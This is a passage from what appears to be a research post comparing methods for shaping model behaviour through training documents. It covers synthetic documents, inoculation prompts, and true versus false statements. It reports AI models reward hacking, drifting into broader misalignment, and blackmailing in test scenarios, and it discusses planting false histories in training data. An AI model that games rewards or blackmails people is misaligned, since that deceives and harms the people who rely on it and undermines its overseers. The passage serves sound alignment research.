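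Supplying reasons is also not enough to change later behaviour. Jose and Stastny's documents explained at length why reward hacking was useful, and Tice and colleagues' documents, which OpenAI reused, included the AI's reasons for its choice. Kutasov and colleagues' most successful examples had the reasoning in the model's own replies. A model may learn more from practising an argument than from predicting text that describes one, but their comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of the examples' quality.

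The direction of the later training seems more important than any of these. The improvements lasted when later training rewarded similar behaviour, or at least included safety examples, and mostly faded when it was neutral. When later training rewarded hacking, the documents made things worse. Baines and colleagues had found that a small share of contrary examples was enough to reverse what a model had learned from documents. However, inoculation prompts worked during the same reinforcement learning in which Jose and Stastny's documents failed, so adverse training does not make every method fail. The prompt was present each time the model hacked, whereas the model had to recall the documents' message itself, and the saliency problem suggests it may not have.

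Override is still the best explanation of why one of Jose and Stastny's experiments worked and the other did not, but the evidence is a single pair of experiments with one model. For a cleaner test, an experimenter could start with one of Hahm and colleagues' characters, use documents to link two behaviours, and then try to break the link with further documents. Varying how many documents build the link would show whether stronger links are harder to break. Hahm and colleagues did prevent the second behaviour, but they did so by training the model not to produce it. This required knowing in advance what the behaviour was, whereas with emergent misalignment it could be almost anything.

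### Would true statements work better?

Jose and Stastny's documents were full of falsehoods, including company projects that never happened and a monograph from 2031. The documents also made a sweeping claim about the history of AI that conflicted with much of what the model already knew. By contrast, the inoculation prompt was arguably true. Developers decide what counts as acceptable in their own training, so a statement that hacking is acceptable there can be correct because they mean it.

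True statements stand up better to scrutiny and web searches than false ones. They also don't require invented institutions, so they should cause less reality drift. A model that discovers its developers have deceived it might doubt them when they tell it something important. One reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire* questions whether models would single out synthetic documents for distrust, since practical constraints shape all training data, but still favours telling models things directly.

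But true statements can make a model behave worse. Reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, and training a model on documents that explain this would strengthen the link that Jose and Stastny wanted to break. Tice and colleagues found that removing ordinary writing about AI, both factual and fictional, from the training text reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. If a grader rewards finished tasks over honesty, telling a reward-seeking model this could make it less honest.

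Some statements are neither simply true nor false when the developer writes them. "Claude does not blackmail people" was false of Claude 4 in the test scenarios, but training on documents that assert it may help make it true of a later model. The developer can avoid a false claim by writing about what it wants Claude to do, or by using clearly fictional stories, as Kutasov and colleagues did. To compare true and false documents fairly, a developer could actually permit hacking in one training environment, describe that policy accurately in one set of documents, and put the same permission in a false history in another set. If the accurate documents also failed to inoculate the model, falsehood would not be the main problem.
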